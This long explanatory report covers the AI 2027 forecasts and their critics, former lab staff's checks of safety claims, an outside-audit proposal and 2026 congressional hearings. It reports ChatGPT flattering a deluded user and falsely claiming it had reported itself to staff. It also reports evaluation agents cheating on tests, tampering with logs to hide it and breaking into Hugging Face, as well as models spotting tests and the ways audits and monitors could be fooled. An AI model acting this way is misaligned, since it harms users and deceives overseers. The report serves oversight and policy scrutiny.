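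For the period after coding is automated, the forecast relies on a research multiplier, the speed of algorithmic progress with AI compared with the speed without it. The time to reach each later milestone is the estimated time human researchers would need, divided by the multiplier. With an average multiplier of 10, a step that would take people five years takes six months. Algorithmic improvements account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power, which AI does not yet speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

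In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from an automated coder to superintelligence in nine months. AI 2027 said at publication that this progress could plausibly take five times as long or a fifth as long. Because that range is so wide, the second half of the scenario has much weaker support than the first.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). It objected mainly to the model's growth curve. The model gave a lot of weight to the possibility that the horizon trend would speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

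If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and infinitely many doublings add up to only 40 months. The curve therefore reaches any time horizon, however long, within 40 months, and the starting point hardly matters. The table shows how long it would take to reach a target at a steady pace and on the accelerating curve.

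| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Steady 4 months each | Each 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 working year | 7.0 | 28 months | 21 months |
| 3 hours | 1 working year | 9.4 | 38 months | 25 months |
| 3 hours | 3 working years | 11.0 | 44 months | 27 months |
| 3 seconds | 1 working year | 21.2 | 85 months | 36 months |

On the accelerating curve, a model that could only manage three-second tasks would be less than a year behind one that could manage three-hour tasks. The forecast therefore barely depends on how good today's models are and makes little use of the data about them. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly and that the forecasters had not justified it.

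There are reasons to expect some acceleration. A person who can work well for a month can usually work well for a year, so lengthening a long horizon may be easier than lengthening a short one. AI should also speed up the research that lengthens the horizons. These reasons support an upward bend in the trend, but not a 10% rule in particular.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He said titotal had found some mistakes, most of which they would fix, and gave titotal a $500 reward. He also agreed that they should have told readers more prominently how much the accelerating curve mattered. But he thought superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, and that it had been reasonable to publish the model at this level of polish. Lifland had already updated the model, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the new version.

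Other commentators mostly agreed that the curve was weak but disagreed about how much that mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the exercise, although its writer had set the chance of acceleration to about zero when experimenting with the code. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who used the second method, had already given a median of January 2032 in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*.

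In July 2025 the authors changed the model in ways that moved its median back by a year and a half. In December they replaced a graph of the horizon trend because they had made a mistake in generating the original curve. Perhaps a million people had already visited the document, and few of them will have seen these substantial corrections.

### How the dates have moved

The scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the time of publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely year, but their medians were later, since a forecast can peak in one year and still have more than half its probability in later years. The title made this distinction easy to miss, and in November 2025 the authors added a note explaining it to the website.

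| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The April 2026 change came mainly from faster growth in METR's time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. With a steady four-month doubling time, the first table gives 2029 for the 80% horizon, so a median of mid-2028 still requires some acceleration.

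In August the group added two more ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, meaning twice as fast, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to about 20. He subtracted 1 from each figure, so that zero means no benefit, and assumed the remainder doubles every five months. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date in spring 2028.

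The estimate of today's uplift is the weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast. METR's study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic employees in April 2026 gave an average of about 4. On Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

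Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Their August AI Futures Project post also states that the dates now assume companies go as fast as is technically possible, so a government slowdown would make the dates wrong even if the model were right.

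Sözcü reported in October 2026 that Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, and the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70% if things continued as they were. The group moved its dates forward again in November, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and presented this as a disagreement with the group. He also complained that people who needed METR to convince them should have changed their minds months earlier.

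By the end of that month, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The economist Ege Erdil, his opponent in the debate, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that this gap was fairly small and that either probability was high enough to need a plan.

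Kokotajlo's forecast changed a lot in a year. In December 2025 his median for an automated coder was late 2029, and by November 2026 he expected superintelligence itself in 2027. This is partly what careful forecasters should do when they get new data. But a few months of METR results and one judgement about Opus 4.6 moved his median by more than a year, which also shows how sensitive the method is.

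### Grading the scenario against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo have compared their predictions with events more openly than most forecasters. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, these quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on track.

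By July 2026 they thought the pace was nearer 75% of the scenario's, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario's rapid phase begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, those 21 months become 28, so that phase would start in August 2027.

The percentage depends heavily on choices about what to count. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but the authors considered this a worse measure. In August they dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from grading a different set. They also revised their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, which made progress since then look slower.

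AI 2027 was right about the main event of early 2026, the rapid spread of coding agents, and about China's lag. It put the best Chinese company six months behind, and its authors later measured a gap of about seven months. It was wrong about security: its fictional company, OpenBrain, has defences against organised criminals and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but the authors judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached that level.

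AI 2027's largest numerical error was in its forecast of how much the public would care about AI, as measured by one survey. The scenario also predicted that China's government would start nationalising AI research in mid-2026 and direct most new chips to a single site. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had seen no sign of this by August.

### The politics and the second scenario

These two misses matter because politics drives the plot of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's managers and the White House keep going mainly because they fear China will overtake them, and public anger forces the October 2027 vote. If the Chinese government is not racing as *AI 2027* described, the committee has less reason to take the risk, though American companies may still race one another.

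The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in summer 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while researchers work on control. Even with the delay, the economy doubles in size roughly every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work.

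A commenter on the announcement thought its political assumptions were not explicit. The plan depends on American leaders accepting by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that it is tied to relations with China. The commenter thought that most politicians see these as separate subjects and that superintelligence still sounds absurd to them. The commenter also asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, which it could probably do under existing emergency powers. *AI 2027* did include a version of this in its slowdown ending.

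### Who read it, and what OpenAI had taught him

About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours. The scenario's best-known reader in government was Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might need to pause AI development, he doubted that China would pause as well. Vance recognized the danger of the race but reached the same conclusion as the managers of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company. There is no public evidence that the scenario changed an American policy.

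Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI contributed less to the numbers in AI 2027 than many readers probably assumed. The time horizons came from METR, and the authors estimated most of the rest from public data, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. AI 2027 lists his experience at the company among its sources, but his duty of confidentiality kept him from publishing the internal reports he had written there.

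His experience shows more clearly in how OpenBrain behaves. Managers treat each warning as inconclusive and ask the worried staff for proof. The company promises to share models with the British government before deployment, then defines deployment to exclude its own internal use. The company and the government push out employees who sympathise with AI safety because they might become whistleblowers, and staff protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. Kokotajlo had watched a company make such decisions from the inside, though a good journalist could have invented all of this after November 2023.

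By 2026 Kokotajlo's contacts at AI companies probably mattered more to his forecasts than what he remembered from OpenAI. The April update cites private discussions with researchers at AI companies who expected automated research sooner than he did, and the August update uses a private estimate by Greenblatt. Outsiders cannot check these conversations, and people at the labs may overestimate their own tools. The group says it gives such claims little weight but still counts them as evidence. It argues that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

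## Former staff who check their old employers' safety claims

Daniel Kokotajlo's recent forecasts rely partly on private conversations that outsiders can't check. Three others who left OpenAI in 2024 worked mostly from evidence that outsiders could examine. Steven Adler studied how ChatGPT treated a vulnerable user. Miles Brundage disputed the company's account of its own history and then designed a system of outside audits. Suchir Balaji questioned whether copyright law lets OpenAI train on other people's work, a legal claim more than a safety claim.

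### Steven Adler and the Brooks transcript

Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where he led product safety and later the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. He was one of the twelve former employees behind the 2025 amicus brief. That autumn he studied a conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. In about three weeks, Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He overcame the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Brooks gave Adler permission to read the transcript, which was more than a million words long.

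Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes how delusional spirals usually develop. Someone offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model affirms it and often helps build on it. The person gets endless reassurance without the objections a friend or therapist would raise. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy.

Adler measured this with classifiers, programs that judge whether a message shows a particular trait. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and published them. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the two had worked together on a study of users' emotional well-being after people testing ChatGPT's new voice in 2024 told it "I'll miss you". Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged "unwavering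 agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and that more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

These figures describe one conversation that Adler chose because it went badly wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI could hardly object to the measure, since it had helped to make it. Adler argued that the company already had tools that could have caught the problem. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". He had left before the conversation took place and had not seen OpenAI's monitoring that year, so he was inferring this from the company's failure to step in.

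Any competent programmer with the transcript could have run the classifiers. Adler's inside experience helped more in checking a claim ChatGPT made near the end of the conversation. Once Brooks suspected that his discoveries were worthless, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it had done so and that staff would review the session. Adler knew that ChatGPT could not start a human review, but its replies were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not. A journalist could have asked the same question, but might not have known to doubt ChatGPT's claim.

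Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's human support staff about the psychological harm he had suffered. They sent him generic advice, including how to change the name ChatGPT called him. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts. The spokesperson did not explain why the support staff had missed such a clear case.

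### The mental health figures

Adler had been checking OpenAI's assurances since the spring. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asked why nobody had caught the problem before release and concluded that OpenAI had not run the right tests. The company had admitted a few days earlier that it had no pre-release tests for sycophancy, so his conclusion did not depend on inside knowledge.

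In October Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would relax its restrictions, including by allowing erotica for adults. Adler responded in a New York Times opinion article, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He described a crisis he had dealt with in 2021, when a customer's role-playing game used OpenAI's technology to generate sexual stories, some involving children. He wrote that people deserved "more than just a company's word" that it had fixed such problems, a line Tangermann quotes in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. Adler wanted OpenAI to report its figures regularly, as some social media companies do.

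OpenAI had published its first figures the day before the article appeared, so they were not a response to it. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that Adler had already called for more disclosure on his blog, which may have helped prompt their publication. But the company was also under pressure from the press, lawsuits and the attorneys general.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that this was about 560,000 people, given Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, so the figures do not show how much harm it caused. OpenAI also gave no earlier figures, so outsiders could not tell whether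 the problem was growing.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. ChatGPT's compliance with the company's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts involving psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. But OpenAI built its new tests around cases its models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use. The 27% and 92% scores therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT handled real conversations about psychosis well, before or after the changes.

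Outside researchers have since found some support for OpenAI's claim. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that when researchers at City University of New York and King's College London posed as a person with symptoms of psychosis, a newer ChatGPT model and Anthropic's Claude tried to calm the conversation down, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions. Researchers at MIT simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases, because they lacked better data (*The Chatbot Delusion Crisis*). Such experiments can show which models behave worse, but only the companies can count how many real people are affected. Adler's demand for regular figures was therefore probably more useful than his percentages.

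In 2026 he has written about AI policy as well as testing. According to the newsletter *AI #157*, he called the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic "the dawning of authoritarian AI". He also helped write Brundage's proposal for audits.

### Brundage's objection over GPT-2

Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness until he left in October 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI published a statement on its approach to safety that presented its handling of GPT-2 in 2019 as a product of outdated thinking. OpenAI wrote that people who expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump had reason to treat weak systems with outsized caution, as it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to release models and learn from their use.

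Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected on X that it had already followed the gradual approach. OpenAI released a small version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, sharing lessons along the way. He said none of this caution came from expecting a sudden jump.

The release dates are public and support Brundage. The early record supports him less clearly, because in its February announcement OpenAI said only that it was withholding the full model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. Only people who took part could say what motivated the decision, so Brundage's inside knowledge matters here, though others at the company may have had different reasons.

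His larger concern was that OpenAI was treating worries as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he thought would be a dangerous attitude towards more advanced systems. He accepted that releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have been fine, but argued that a precaution has to be judged by what people knew when they took it. OpenAI does not appear to have answered him publicly.

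### AVERI's proposal for audits

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit. Its goal, he wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*, is to make outside audits of frontier labs "effective and universal". Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarised his argument as AI companies should not grade their own homework. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading labs, who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

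*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check a company's claims about safety and security against non-public evidence, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The social harms would include cases like Brooks's. The auditors would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it.

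Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
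| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across teams | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | Full access to all models; any system, decision or relevant staff member; continuous monitoring | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
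| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if investment began soon. They designed level 4 to satisfy parties that assume the company is trying to deceive them, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty.

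One problem they address is that a company might show auditors a safer system than the one it uses. In an April interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) called this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. At level 2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the model the company had deployed.

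Shortly before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations without full monitoring. A level 1 audit of a single product would probably have missed that decision. Level 2 auditors might have found it, because they would read incident records and ask staff how the company makes decisions in practice, but only if they had sampled the right team.

Former employees know where to look when auditing a lab, but many still own shares in it that they cannot easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly and require everyone else to disclose theirs. People who recently left the company could still do narrow technical work under an independent lead. A harder conflict arises when the company pays its own auditor, who may fear losing the next contract after a bad report. The group wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of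 2026.

Brundage's years at OpenAI probably helped him know which records exist and how a written policy can differ from practice. But much of the proposal comes from financial auditing, aviation and arms control, and most of its authors never worked at a lab. An outsider could have designed most of it, but would have found it harder to raise money from lab staff.

The labs do not appear to have answered the proposal point by point, and its influence is hard to separate from that of other campaigns for audits. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level reached in current practice. In November METR published a report from inside Anthropic, which suggests that at least one lab was granting deeper access. Three of METR's staff had helped write the proposal.

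Legal requirements for outside checks have developed more slowly. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits. SB 53 only requires large developers to say, when they release a new frontier model, how far they involved outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, goes further and generally asks developers of the riskiest models to use independent outside evaluators. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override any state rules on audits.

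### Suchir Balaji on fair use

Balaji worked at OpenAI for almost four years and helped collect the internet data used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024. In October he published an essay, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, and gave an interview to the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over copyright. He died that November, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

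Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji went through all four and concluded that none favoured ChatGPT.

Balaji thought the market effect was the most important, and his main evidence came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. He cited a study by Gordon Burtch and colleagues that found visits fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. Questions declined most on subjects ChatGPT was good at, while activity in Reddit's programming communities did not decline, so ChatGPT is a likely cause. Balaji also argued that OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers proved there was a market for training data, which unlicensed copying would damage.

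He used information theory, which measures information in bits, to estimate what share of the information in ChatGPT's output comes from its training data and what share comes from random choices as it writes. If a piece of text carries 1 bit per character and random choices supply 0.2, the training data supplies the other 0.8, or 80%. Training a model to give reliable answers also makes it less random, which raises the training data's share. On this measure, a chatbot could depend heavily on its sources without ever copying a sentence.

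The measure has two weaknesses as a test of copyright. It counts authors' own expression, but also facts, grammar and methods, which copyright does not protect. A student who learned physics from textbooks and answered every exam question correctly would also score highly. The measure also describes what a model takes from its whole dataset, while a court has to decide what the developer took from a particular author. Stack Overflow is an awkward example because its contributors publish answers under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them with credit.

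OpenAI told the Times that its training on publicly available data is fair use and supported by long-standing precedent. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on similar defences from other companies. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He compared competition from AI writing to competition from schoolchildren taught to write well. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence. He wrote that a fair use defence would often fail when AI products flood the market with competing works.

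Chhabria's reasoning is close to Balaji's claim about substitution, but it requires much better evidence than a drop in visits to one website. Both judges rejected the argument about lost licensing fees because authors have no right to be paid for fair use.

Balaji was not a lawyer, and everything important in his essay came from public sources. But he knew from working at OpenAI how the company had gathered its data. He told the Times that staff had treated the work as a research project and so assumed they could use almost anything online, and that he reconsidered after ChatGPT became a commercial product. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that he probably had documents relevant to their case.

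## Jacob Coxon and the hearings of 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he offered almost no evidence that outsiders could check, but he reached a far larger audience than Steven Adler, Miles Brundage or Suchir Balaji. Four weeks later he testified to the New York City Council, shortly after Daniel Kokotajlo warned a Senate subcommittee against letting AI systems build their own successors.

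Coxon is a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge. He spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his interview with the Wall Street Journal, he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety work. He found that work sincere, but concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

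### The resignation thread

Coxon announced his departure in a series of posts on X, which *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes at length. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that does the research needed to produce its own, more capable successor.

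Coxon expected readers to ask why people who feared extinction would keep building the technology. He thought many at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, but they believed no competitor would be as responsible as they were, so they felt they had to build it first. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he called this an arrogant gamble for a private company and said that anyone taking it would need extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. He was optimistic about a better path because he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a slower pace. He was less hopeful about other countries, and Calcalist reported his suggestion that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

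Coxon and Anthropic largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether competitors can coordinate. Working on pretraining gave him no special insight into that question. His experience is more useful on how models behave and what people at the labs believe. For example, he told Mills it was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that they knew when someone was testing them.

Coxon had not himself seen Anthropic compromise on safety, though someone who read only the posts could easily have thought he had watched it break its own safety rules. He told Mills he expected compromises later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

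Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably smaller. By September 10 Fortune (2026) put the views at over 150 million. Similar warnings had attracted much less attention, including one from an Anthropic safety researcher who left earlier in the year to pursue poetry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon was repeating what others had already said. The public agreement of serving employees was new. Cal Newport, a computer scientist sceptical of such claims, wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that these responses were more shocking than the resignation itself.

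### The replies from Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" get one.

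Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible competitors would otherwise win. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon had said much the same about executives. But the three men had worked at the same company, so they may have been describing the same conversations.

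There is broader evidence that the fear is real. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. She also reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Neither the survey nor the letter shows that the danger is as great as Coxon thinks, but they make it hard to dismiss his account of what lab employees believe as an exaggeration.

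Anthropic did not immediately comment on his departure. Huamani notes that the company had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, which brought his public position closer to Coxon's. But Amodei still runs one of the companies in the race, and Coxon wanted Anthropic to stop racing.

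Coxon's timeline met more resistance than his description of the labs. In a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by To Vima, he said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He told WIRED that colleagues described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. That is a good reason not to treat an insider's certainty as evidence. But unlike in 2023, the labs now use AI for a growing share of their own research, so the engineer's mistake does not show that Coxon is wrong.

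### Congress reacts

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill, which would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

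Congress had little time to act. The House was due to meet on only four more days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Not all Democrats found Coxon persuasive. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said "I think he's wrong" and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee because it would save their staff from learning about AI.

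### The Senate hearing on rogue AI

On September 30, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Josh Hawley, who had questioned William Saunders and Helen Toner two years earlier, chaired it. He said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined to appear. The senators therefore had to learn about the attack on Hugging Face from people outside OpenAI.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, gave the fullest account of the hack. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the hack "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious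 effort to cheat and conceal it.

Kokotajlo used the incident to explain what worried him about the next few years. In his opening statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that there was about a 50% chance they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. The group that attacked Hugging Face, which called itself the "Swarm", had about a thousand members. A company that had automated its research would run swarms hundreds of times larger, about the size of the AI workforce in his *AI 2027* scenario. People who now manage AI systems much as they would employees would become more like a board of directors, relying on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening.

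He also expected people to get worse at noticing when a model was pursuing goals of its own. Models increasingly recognise evaluations, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but he thought this was coming to an end. Models were also becoming good enough at hacking to hide what they had done.

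Other witnesses supported parts of this. Painter's account of the logs showed that agents already try to hide what they have done. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. When Gallego asked how far away such systems were, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months."

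Kokotajlo relied almost entirely on public material, including statements by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier and did not claim to know what had happened there in July. This made his testimony easier to check, but it also meant that his former job added little beyond getting him invited to speak.

The first of his two requests was for much more transparency. He said that there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, but that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on site. He compared this to letting an investigator at Jurassic Park ask about one dead worker but not about the other dinosaur escapes.

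He also wanted the labs to use less of their computing power to automate research. He said recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of it for AI research and development. Cutting that share to 10% would leave more for customers and safety research. But if a company's total computing power tripled every year, 10% of it would be as much as half is today after about 18 months. Someone would also have to decide which experiments count as safety research, and the companies would have a strong incentive to define it broadly.

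The senators spent much of the hearing on liability and China, according to Liu. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law might already allow some claims. But he wanted Congress to consider strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

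Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. He has a point about agents released to the public, but the Chinese government might be much more tolerant of research inside a lab, which is where the race Kokotajlo described takes place.

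### David Robinson's essay

Three days later, on October 3, news broke that another OpenAI employee had quit. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the company's safety team, explained his decision in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thought too dangerous for more capable systems. He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

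Robinson wanted AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. The comparison fits what happened in July quite well, since OpenAI had resumed its evaluations without the monitors that read the models' reasoning, and a plant designed on Robinson's principles would not start up with a safety system switched off. It fits less well when the danger comes from the model itself. Backup systems work best when they fail independently. A reactor does not try to disable its own alarms, but agents that tamper with logs might defeat several layers at once.

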